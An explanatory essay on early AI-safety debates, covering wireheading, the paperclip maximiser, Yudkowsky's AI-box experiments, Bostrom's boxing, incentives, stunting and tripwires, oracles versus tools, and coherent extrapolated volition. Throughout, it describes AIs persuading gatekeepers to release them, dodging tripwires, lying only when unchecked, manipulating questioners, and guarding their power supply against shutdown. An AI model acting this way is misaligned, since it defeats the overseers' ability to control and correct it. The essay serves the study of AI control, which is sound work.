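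Loosemore proposed that part of the program, which he called checking code, would compare the machine's goals with what its programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called such code "an extremely good idea" in a 2011 paper, but worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without checking first.

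The two men were describing different instructions. Loosemore was right that a rule to ask permission before every action forbids unapproved brain surgery, but a goal of maximising satisfaction does not forbid it, because surgery is one way to produce satisfaction. The rule still needs sound definitions of an action and of permission, or the machine could influence the programmers' answer by how it phrased the question.

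Loosemore also doubted that anyone would build the kind of machine his opponents feared. He thought they assumed an AI that reasons with explicit logical statements and maximises a score, and that no such system had come close to general intelligence. He proposed instead a mind in which many small elements adjust to one another under a large number of weak constraints, so that no single badly written goal could control everything. He cited the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design.

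The human examples suggest that a mind need not be a rigid maximiser, but they are weak evidence of safety. Hibbard thought it would be dangerous to give people superintelligence because they are selfish. Loosemore predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would redesign itself to be safe, but this argument is weaker still because it depends on the AI regarding its literal goal as a fault.

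In 2023 Yudkowsky and Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, disagreed about whether the early argument was that AI would have trouble understanding human values, or only that AI would not act on them. Yudkowsky's writings from 2006 and 2008 give some support to each reading. He called the real problem of Friendly AI "one of communication", and the molecular faces result from a failure to convey what counts as a smile. But in the example of the wired faces, the AI has learned the right category and still causes disaster.

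Large language models can discuss human intentions quite well long before they reach superintelligence. That weakens the argument about timing, since developers now have a system that understands much of what they mean before they have one too powerful to correct. It does not settle Bostrom's argument, because a system can describe someone's intentions accurately without having the goal of fulfilling them.

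### Wireheading

An AI that learns from rewards could also wirehead, which means taking control of the reward itself. Hibbard's machine could get more reward by making people smile, by making fake smiles, or by changing the memory cell that records its reward, in which case it would no longer need any faces.

Bostrom treated wireheading as a form of perverse instantiation. Grace summarises his comparison with animals, which usually have to do something in the outside world, such as find food, to get a pleasant internal state. An AI with enough access to its own workings could produce the state directly. The better it understood itself, the easier this would be, so a reward that guided a simple system well might fail with a more intelligent one.

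A machine that only stimulates itself might be harmless. Muehlhauser and Helm pointed out in a footnote that reinforcement learners like those of 2012 might never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware. For that reason, they based their argument on machines that value states of the world instead of a reward signal.

A more capable wireheader would be dangerous if it cared about future rewards as well as the present one. Suppose it has set its reward to the maximum and has a 1 per cent chance each year of being switched off, so it can expect to run for about 100 years. If it could cut that risk to 0.1 per cent by securing its power supply and keeping people away, it could expect to run for about 1,000 years and collect ten times the total reward. But if its total reward had an upper limit that it could reach at once,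 it would have no reason to keep itself running. The danger therefore depends on how its designers defined the reward.

### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for a failure in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at people's expense. The result might be exactly what people asked for, but the damage comes from everything the AI builds along the way, rather than from how it achieves the goal, as in a perverse instantiation.

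One of his examples, usually credited to Minsky, is an AI whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof would harm nobody, but the AI might look for one by turning the solar system into computers, including the atoms in the mathematicians who had asked the question.

Bostrom's other example is the paperclip maximiser, which he kept from his 2003 paper. Someone might tell an AI that runs a factory to make as many paperclips as possible, though nobody would want it to fill the universe with them. The goal has no stopping point because one more paperclip is always an improvement.

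Grace reports Bostrom's argument that asking for exactly ten would not give the AI a stopping point, because it could always try to become more certain that there really are ten. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. Building better cameras and counting again might raise its chance of having reached the goal to 99.99 per cent. The AI has no other goal to weigh against this tiny improvement, so it builds the cameras and then looks for a way to check them.

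The argument applies only to an AI that prefers any increase in the probability of achieving its goal, however small, and gives no weight to the resources it uses. Several participants in the reading group disputed this. One cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", or accept the first option that is good enough. Grace suggested that goals with a short deadline, goals that take few resources to achieve, or an aversion to risk would give an AI less reason to invest in infrastructure.

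Satisficing would only partly help. An AI whose goal is a 99 per cent chance of making ten paperclips doesn't need to turn the Earth into cameras, but a plan that does so would also meet the goal. The designers would have to add a preference for small plans, and define "small" in a way that the AI could not satisfy perversely.

Another participant proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world, which should go on as usual. On this view, if programmers can specify "make ten paperclips" correctly, they should be able to specify the rest. The reply is that a paperclip is much easier to define than "as usual". Even a harmless AI changes the world a little when it buys wire, so it needs a way to decide which changes count. People decide this using many values they have never written down.

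In a passage that Grace quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories about losing control of AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters. He thought being smart is different from wanting something, which is close to Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. Pinker's criticism applies better to stories about ambitious robots than to the paperclip maximiser, which does not want power for its own sake.

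## Keeping an AI in a box

Boxing an AI means confining it so that it can affect the world only through restricted channels, such as a text screen that its programmers read. The aim is to prevent damage if the AI has the wrong goal. The programmers could still ask it for help and decide which of its answers to act on.

Drexler was an early supporter of keeping an AI in a box. Vinge reported in 1993 that Drexler agreed superhuman machines were coming and threatened people's position in the world, but thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers and safely examine and use their results.

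### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses, with limited access to outside data, while their masters thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that within what felt to the prisoners like a few years, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, ten years for a prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

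A confined machine is useful only if people act on what it tells them, and they may not foresee all the consequences. But the masters in Vinge's story decide how many messages they read and how long they wait before acting on one. The prisoner's speed gives it more time to prepare each message but doesn't make the masters read more of them. His argument against confinement is therefore strongest when people depend on the machine's advice and weaker when they rarely consult it.

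Vinge gave a reason to expect dependence, though he was discussing rules built into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous models without them. A project that confined its machine while its rivals did not would face the same pressure.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a two-player game. His page about it opens with an imaginary conversation. One speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but that a more intelligent one would persuade them to let it out. The first speaker can't imagine any words having that effect, since it is always possible to say no. The second then proposes a test in which he will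 play the AI and the doubter will play the "gatekeeper" who decides whether to release it. They will talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out, the AI player pays ten dollars.

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians list in July that he had run the test twice and had written a protocol based on what happened. The only rules agreed for those two sessions were secrecy and a minimum time, though he wrote that he had followed the AI player's side of the protocol in both.

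Under the protocol, the AI player may lie and ignore the usual ethical limits on persuasion, but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so tricking them into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by arguing well or badly, refusing flatly or dropping out of character. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

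Michael Wiik, another member of the list, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove if the AI player lied, including when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on whether anyone broke the rules and must also announce the AI's release.

Yudkowsky's page lists only the two sessions of 2002. In a 2008 blog post, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he wrote that he had won both and later played three more, which he never added to the page. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he checked that they could afford to lose the money before he played.

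| Session | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | Released |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | Released |
| Third | Not named | Gatekeeper pays if he succeeds | Released |
| Fourth | Not named | Gatekeeper pays if he succeeds | Not released |
| Fifth | Not named | Gatekeeper pays if he succeeds | Not released |

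He stopped after the second loss because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

### What five sessions can show

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are most useful as a reply to people who are certain they could always refuse to let an AI out. The first two gatekeepers had said they could not imagine what an AI might say to change their minds, and a human then changed their minds by typing to them. One such case is enough to show that this confidence is a poor guide to what a person will do.

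The sessions are much weaker evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Three releases in five sessions are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 per cent, and that range assumes the gatekeepers were a random sample of the people who might one day guard an AI. Yudkowsky chose his first opponents because they argued for boxing, and the later ones because they offered money. He thought the later players were mostly curious and did not sincerely believe that no AI could persuade them. They also stood to lose far more by giving in. Since the players and the stakes changed together, nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky's two losses were due to the players, the stakes or chance.

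Secrecy also makes the wins hard to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from looking at a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for *that*. His worry about hindsight is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning argument would work on someone guarding a real machine. It might have worked only because the machine was imaginary. His only hint was that there was no clever trick and he "did it the hard way". As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a reader of the page, suggested letting other people question the gatekeeper in public before each session, so that everyone could see how firmly the gatekeeper intended to refuse.

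A real gatekeeper would risk much more than ten dollars by releasing an AI. But a real AI might also have something to offer, such as an actual cure for a relative's illness. The game leaves out both pressures, so it isn't clear whether the gatekeeper's job is easier or harder in the game than it would be in reality.

The game also gives one person the power to release the AI, which a careful project would avoid. If three gatekeepers each had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, all three had to agree, and their decisions were independent, the chance of a release would fall to about 22 per cent. Their decisions would probably not be independent, because the same AI would talk to all three, and an argument that persuaded one might persuade the others. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among possible variants but said he had no time to try them.

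Other people also played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage described playing one session as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and drafted changes to them. Because the rules differed, adding such results to Yudkowsky's five would not give a more reliable estimate of how often the AI wins.

### Confinement as an academic question

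Philosophers took up confinement a few years later, and they were more interested in what a box would have to keep in than in whether an AI could win an argument. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post, reports a talk in which David Chalmers compared four ways of making machines more intelligent: programming them directly, copying brains, learning, and simulated evolution. He presented evolution inside a virtual world as both the most plausible route and the safest. Minds that evolved in a world people had built and could watch would be confined from the start. One of his conditions was "no red pills", after the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill wakes people from a simulated world.

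In his 2010 article, Chalmers gave two reasons for using a virtual world. An AI with a body would compete with people for space and energy, and it could injure them. An AI in a simulation could act freely while researchers watched how it behaved in many settings before giving it access to the real world. But he was now less hopeful about the later stages. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would, so he treated the virtual world as a precaution for the first generations of AI.

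Chalmers also divided safety measures into internal constraints, which shape the AI itself, including its values and abilities, and external constraints, which govern its relations with people. A journal held a symposium on his article, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* Chalmers thanked the contributors for 26 pieces. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the FHI, examined boxing for machines that only answer questions. It looked for problems and methods common to many designs, on the grounds that nobody could predict which approach to general AI would succeed.

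### Four ways to limit what an AI can do

Bostrom discussed boxing in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, as part of what he called the control problem. He described the control problem as a special case of a problem familiar to economists, in which one party appoints another to act in its interest and can't be sure the other will. The sponsors of an AI project face an ordinary version of this with their programmers, and can use background checks and auditors. The project then faces a new version with the machine. Testing the machine's behavior will not solve this new version, because of the treacherous turn. IEET's summary of the chapter stresses that developers must have a solution in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be too powerful to restrain.

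Bostrom divided the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. This resembles Chalmers's division, except that Chalmers counted limits on an AI's abilities as internal, along with its values, while Bostrom grouped them with confinement. He named four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

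**Boxing** can be physical or informational. Physical boxing lets the AI act on the outside world only through chosen channels. Bostrom recommended a metal mesh to block radio signals, and remarked that designers could easily have overlooked this need. He took the discovery of any such oversight as a sign that there may be others. In a note he suggested that people who have been certain *N* times that a system was safe, and wrong each time, should next time put the chance that it is safe no higher than 1/(*N* + 1). After four such mistakes, that is 20 per cent.

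Informational containment restricts what the AI can tell people. Its designers could cut it off from the internet, limit it to plain text, or allow it only to answer yes or no. They could not cut it off completely and still learn from it. Even researchers who watched only the machine's power use would receive information, and an AI that expected this could choose its behaviour to influence them. Bostrom cites Chalmers on this point. A machine that nobody observed would be safe but "rather useless".

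**Incentives** give the AI reasons to cooperate whatever its final goal is. Bostrom compared this with a charitable foundation that obeys the law because the state could otherwise fine it or close it down. Laws can't restrain a machine with a decisive strategic advantage, so he considered rewards that the project could control. One idea, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is to make an AI that wants a series of secret numbers. The project would hand them out one at a time and destroy the rest if the AI tried to seize them.

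In Bostrom's example, the first number gives the AI 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what is left, and so on. Rebelling always carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next number, while cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk. The additional risk therefore lowers the satisfaction the AI can expect by about 0.99 per cent of what remains. All the later numbers together provide only 1 per cent, and the AI could expect to receive most of them by cooperating, so it has almost nothing to gain from a long-term plot.

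Offering an AI a reward for cooperating works only if it trusts people to deliver it. Bostrom pointed out that the AI might expect them to change their minds, fail to notice that it had done its part, or die. People also have to recognise whether the AI has served their interests, which is a large part of the original problem. Bostrom also described what he called anthropic capture. An AI that wants only a modest reward might suspect that it lives in a computer simulation whose makers reward good behaviour, and cooperate for that reason even if it could take over the world. This would restrain only an AI with easily satisfied goals and suitable beliefs about who might be simulating it.

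**Stunting** limits the AI's hardware, memory or information. Too little stunting leaves the AI clever enough to improve itself, and too much leaves "just another piece of dumb software". Bostrom doubted that developers could keep a superintelligence ignorant by teaching it only one subject, because even a collection of facts about chemistry contains clues about the people who gathered them, their instruments and the state of their science. He thought slower hardware could still help during development, because researchers could test the system at several levels of ability.

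**Tripwires** are tests that shut the system down if they detect something dangerous, possibly without its knowledge. They may monitor its behaviour, how fast its abilities grow, or its internal reasoning. For example, a project could install a fake internet connection and see whether an AI that is supposed to have no interest in the internet tries to use it. Bostrom warned that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the system back on. He also noted that some neural networks are too opaque for anyone to monitor their reasoning, and that this might be a reason not to use them. Developers later built the leading AI systems out of neural networks, so tripwires that monitor reasoning now depend on research into reading what happens inside those networks.

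### A useful precaution that nobody should rely on

On page 130 Bostrom wrote that physical confinement is easy to arrange, suits many kinds of AI, combines with most other methods and is unlikely to cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. It also makes the AI less useful and may encourage a false sense of security, though he thought people could avoid the false security by treating confinement as "icing on the cake". He gave human gatekeepers a similar role as an "auxiliary safety measure". He warned that "Human beings are not secure systems", which is almost word for word Yudkowsky's standard reply to people who proposed a box.

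The main text doesn't mention the AI-box experiments. Note 6 (p. 283) describes them as "one informal experiment" in which the AI escaped in three cases out of five, and cites "Yudkowsky 2002". The total matches Yudkowsky's account, but the 2002 page lists only two sessions, and the other three come from the 2008 post. The note also says the AI player had two hours, though that was only the minimum. It doesn't mention the money, the secrecy or how Yudkowsky chose his opponents.

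Bostrom concluded that Yudkowsky's wins in the experiments are evidence against relying on a gatekeeper, because a superintelligence can do whatever a human can. He found little reassurance in Yudkowsky's losses. He acknowledged that real gatekeepers might have stronger reasons to refuse, but thought a superintelligence might still succeed where a human would fail. The small number of sessions does little to weaken his argument, which requires only that persuasion be possible.

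Bostrom kept the argument that people are the weak point of any box. Vinge and Yudkowsky had discussed boxing mainly as a mistaken solution, but Bostrom presented it as one precaution among several. This is partly because Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a box would be enough, while Bostrom was asking whether a project that already had other protections should add one, so their answers don't conflict. Some people at the Singularity Institute and the FHI had also come to support boxing as an easy extra precaution before Bostrom's book appeared.

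*Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book, missed the change and reported that he thinks the AI would eventually get out. Bostrom wrote only that boxing fails *if* the AI persuades or tricks its gatekeeper, and that nobody should assume it can't.

His more favourable view is the better one for machines that are not yet superintelligent. Even Yudkowsky's imaginary speaker had conceded that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than people. But weaker systems can still escape a badly made box. In 2026 AI agents left the test environments meant to contain them, as OpenAI reported that August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

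Calling boxing an auxiliary measure could also make developers careless about it. If two barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, both will fail only one time in a hundred. But the failures would not be independent if a superintelligence were looking for a way through. In note 27 to the chapter, Bostrom advised developers to design each safety mechanism as if it were the only one, comparing combined mechanisms to a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket, which still lets water out.

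*Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's guide to these pages, raised a different doubt. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to delay a superintelligence without giving people a way to use its full abilities, and meanwhile a less careful project may build one with no restraints. Bostrom accepted this about severe stunting, since some other system would then start the intelligence explosion a little later. Vinge had made a similar point about competition in 1993. The value of the time a box gives its owners depends on whether they can find a safe way to use the machine before someone else builds another.

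## AI that only answers questions or serves as a tool

Writers on AI risk use the word "oracle" for a powerful AI that only answers questions, while people take every action. In the tenth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with three other types of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue broad and possibly very long-term aims. A tool isn't an agent, meaning that its designers did not build it to pursue goals.

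The types overlap. Bostrom counted a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle because it answers questions about arithmetic, but it is also a tool. A general oracle could be a tool too, or an agent whose goal is to give correct answers. People who argued about oracles before the book did not always mean the same kind.

### Oracles before the book

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. Yudkowsky was discussing the idea by email by 2007. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he answered people who kept reinventing it and asking why an AI that only answered questions would need goals, or need to be Friendly. He replied that it needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, pick one answer from a vast number, and perhaps improve its own code. He thought people miss this because answering a question feels effortless, as when someone glances at a watch and says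 "7:30" without noticing the skills involved.

This shows that a good oracle must search effectively, but not that it must have preferences about anything outside the search. A chess program, for example, finds moves very well and has no preferences about the world beyond the board.

Yudkowsky also worried about the people asking the questions, because he did not trust humans to direct powers that no human could have invented. He thought a fully Friendly AI would manage the consequences of using those powers itself.

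*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom of the FHI, studies the proposal at length. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but would still be dangerous, and that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties.

### Karnofsky's map software

The best-known case for tools came from outside this circle, from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. Some of his complaints were about how the institute worked, but his main objections were to its account of AI risk.

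His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Because the program isn't trying to increase any single quantity in the world, it has no reason to trick the user into taking a particular road.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from the data they have, which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result, they can choose to build the tool.

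Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, since practically all existing software could run as one. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, acted as an agent when it competed on television, but it could just as easily list its best answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. Omohundro's paper on AI drives did not persuade him otherwise, because it defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them, which assumes the point he disputed.

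Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that an AI powerful enough to matter would have to improve itself and so become an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and come out as a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. The third was that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He accepted that this could happen, but doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and thought security measures against such people would do more good.

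If Karnofsky was right, the institute was making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build agents. Even if it designed an agent meant to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody could test the theory before the world depended on it. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where systems with proofs of security still fail because a proof is wrong or uses the wrong definition of "secure". A tool would let people examine its reasoning and experiment with a set of goals before giving them to an agent. It might help enough to make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete.

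Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent figure, and he called tools much safer than agents, but not harmless. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the institute either deserved the complaints, including the one about tools, or had failed to answer them clearly in writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong the same year. He allowed that such a tool, which he called a planning oracle, might be the best design. But he thought "Just make suggestions" was only an English phrase, and that anyone trying to turn it into mathematics would face most of the problems of building a Friendly agent. He concluded that the work would require the same specialists.

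Yudkowsky argued in part that general planning is much harder than finding a route. No program can examine every possible plan, so its answer depends on the shortcuts it uses to search. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

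Yudkowsky also doubted that people could understand the results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only by pointing to billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, nobody could confirm unaided that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Programmers might respond by rewarding the machine for accurate predictions that the user understands. In an example of how this could fail, which Yudkowsky took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

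That machine chooses its message by what will happen once someone reads it, whereas Karnofsky's tool scores the action and then reports it. Grace later explained why this difference matters in her guide to the chapter's pages on tools. Making a plan sound attractive doesn't help a machine find the plan that would make the most paperclips *if someone followed it*, but it does help a machine that is looking for the most productive thing to say. So the example does not refute Karnofsky's design, but it does show that the reporting step must not be a second search for whatever persuades the user.

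Yudkowsky had a better answer to the claim that tools are the default, which was that developers leave people out of decisions when consulting them is more trouble than it is worth. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars correct skids without first suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Grace similarly thought that supervision might be a small burden compared with a catastrophe and still too large for supervised AIs to compete with the rest. Large language models have since given both sides some support. They answered questions on almost any subject without needing ambitions of their own, but developers soon began to run them as agents too.

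Karnofsky and Yudkowsky came closer to their main disagreement in the comments. Karnofsky believed that good interfaces could make most software understandable. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's contest for recommending films, a blend of 107 algorithms whose recommendations would be hard for anyone to explain. Karnofsky accepted that general AI might have to differ from normal software, but asked for examples of existing programs that people had been unable to develop as tools.

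In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent and preferred an oracle. He thought a superintelligence might need goals at some stage of its development. Unless its programmers removed all of these goals, the finished "tool" would be an agent that used people to carry out its plans.

### Making an oracle useful

Bostrom was more hopeful about oracles than Yudkowsky had been in 2008. He argued that developers could box an oracle and also give it a modest goal, which he called "domesticity". The goal would still need to be chosen carefully, because an oracle with the goal of answering as many questions correctly as possible would have reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. Bostrom suggested loading a single question, letting the machine answer it and shut down, and resetting it before the next. He also warned that an instruction such as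 "minimise your impact" relies on human concepts, which a superintelligence might abandon as scientists abandoned phlogiston, the substance once supposed to explain fire.

People could get some use even from an oracle they did not trust. They could ask for a mathematical proof, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. When checking every answer would take too much work, they could check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the answers were false, the chance of finding none of the false ones in a sample of 100 would be about 0.6 per cent. But a dishonest oracle might give false answers only when it predicted that nobody could check them.

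For such cases, Bostrom proposed asking several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. Oracles could lie in many different ways, but a question has only one true answer, so agreement would suggest that the answer is true, though less strongly if the oracles shared the same mistaken beliefs.

Bostrom argues that even an honest oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage (p. 148), which is close to Yudkowsky's earlier worry about who asks the questions. He also keeps the 2012 paper's conclusion that an oracle may be safer than other kinds of AI but still isn't safe.

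The other types have the same problem, because each can largely imitate the rest. An oracle can write instructions for whatever a genie would do, and a genie can obey an order to answer questions. Bostrom saw little reason to give a confined genie equipment when it could produce a blueprint for people to inspect. A genie could also describe the outcome before acting. Grace pointed out that this preview would not help much if the genie unknowingly misunderstood its user's values, since it would not know which details to mention.

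### Plans that nobody intended

Bostrom introduced the tool proposal as something that "some say", and began with the comparison to ordinary software. He argued that such software often fails to do what its programmers intended but does limited damage because it is weak, so its record is little evidence about a superintelligence. He also argued that a collection of specialised programs could not replace a general one, because the tasks are too varied and keep changing. He noted that one of those tasks is programming, the skill on which a seed AI depends.

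His main argument is that programmers who don't know how to solve a problem can define what counts as a solution and let the machine search for one, but a powerful enough search may find a "perverse instantiation", a plan that meets their definition but not their intent. If people carry out the plan because a tool recommended it, the result is the same as if the machine had carried it out itself.

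The search can also be dangerous while it is running. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, including what data to gather and which computers to use. It might find that the best way to reach an answer starts with taking over more computers and stopping anyone who could interrupt it. It would then be behaving like an agent, even though nobody gave it that aim.

Box 9 gives examples of strange solutions from blind search. In one, the British researcher Adrian Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, he used a chip with only 100 logic gates and no clock, which normally keeps a circuit's operations in step. A computer generated 50 random configurations, tried each on the chip, and bred new ones from the best. Within 3,000 generations it had a working circuit of 37 gates. Five of those gates were not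 connected to the rest, but the circuit failed without them.

In another experiment, the algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reported that the network of transistors instead became a radio receiver that picked up radio waves from a nearby PC.

These experiments show that a search can succeed by means its designers never considered, without wanting anything. They are weaker evidence about Karnofsky's tool, because both algorithms tried their designs on real hardware and could exploit whatever was in the room. A program that calculates from stored data and cannot act could not seize more computers, though people might still build a harmful design it produced. Bostrom's second danger therefore depends on whether programmers can keep a very capable search within those limits.

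He concluded that it may be better to build an agent on purpose. If designers kept its values separate from its beliefs, they could inspect the values and partly predict what it would do. This advantage exists only if they can build the machine that way, which is not how developers build today's neural networks. Karnofsky's proposal also depends on a clean separation between calculating and acting.

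### The four types compared

Bostrom ended the chapter with a comparison of the types, which the table condenses.

| Type | Can developers box it? | Can they give it modest goals? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Gives its operator great power, with little protection against foolish use |
| Genie | Partly | Partly | Shares many drawbacks of oracles and sovereigns |
| Sovereign | No | Mostly not | Its designers must get it right the first time |
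| Tool | Perhaps | Not rated | Powerful search may lead to harmful plans or agent-like behaviour |

He did not say which type is safest. An oracle allows the most precautions, but a corrupt operator could misuse it. A sovereign allows few precautions, but its operator can't hijack it once it is running, and its designers might build in some protection against foolish use.

Karnofsky offered his proposal in 2012 as a reason to doubt the institute's whole programme. In his book, Bostrom presents it as one of four designs and warns that its safety may be an illusion. He responds to the analogy with ordinary software, and he counters the claim that a program without desires is safe by showing how a search could cause harm without having any. In both responses he takes up Yudkowsky's point that useful answers require powerful optimisation, and he explains it more clearly than Yudkowsky did in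 2008.

Despite his warning, Bostrom agreed that existing AI software works as a tool and doesn't threaten humanity's survival. He also thought people could ask even an untrustworthy oracle to point out flaws in a proposed AI design in twenty words or fewer. This is a cautious version of Karnofsky's hope that a tool would help solve the problem of Friendliness.

The chapter does not examine what made Google Maps reassuring, which is that the user sees the alternatives and their likely consequences before choosing. It also does not address Karnofsky's argument that an agent would probably fail however many experts had checked its goals, because nobody could test it first. That argument counts directly against building agents on purpose.

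## Coherent extrapolated volition and the choice of an AI's values

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that programmers should leave the choice of an AI's values to the AI. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and would act on that. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (pp. 209–227), Bostrom made this proposal, usually called CEV, his main example of how to choose an AI's values. He assumed for the sake of argument that programmers could already load any value they liked into a machine, and discussed the separate problem of how to do so in the previous chapter.

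### What people would want

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would choose under better conditions.

The definition of CEV describes those conditions in short clauses. If Fred "knew more", he would ask for box B. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" concerns desires that people would rather not have. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred can never justify killing and hopes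 to outgrow it, so the murder is not part of his volition. "Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should predict people who have gone on learning from one another, rather than a person who has sat thinking alone in a padded cell.

Two more clauses limit when the AI may act. The extrapolation has to converge, meaning that the AI can predict the result with some confidence. If the result depends on chance or on decisions people have not made yet, the AI should leave their options open. People's wishes also have to cohere, or broadly agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong and clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60 per cent.

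The last clauses apply people's wishes to the method itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude some of their own desires. Bostrom's example is an alcoholic who wants a drink but also wants not to want it. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the AI rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would prefer something else. Yudkowsky therefore called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting process that might set up a world government or a few background rules, or might switch itself off.

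Bostrom illustrated coherence by noting that cultures have different favourite dishes but can agree that food should not be poisonous. To extend his example, imagine a town of 100 people, 60 of one religion and 40 of another, where each group wants its own food laws to bind everyone. Fifteen people support this only because they mistakenly believe the forbidden foods cause disease, and the AI predicts that they would drop the demand if they knew more. The other 85 would still disagree strongly, so the AI leaves the food laws alone and doesn't have to decide which religion is true. If poison then gets into the town's flour unnoticed, the AI removes it without being asked, because it predicts that practically everyone would want that if they knew.

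Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good one to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

### A paper its author expected to replace

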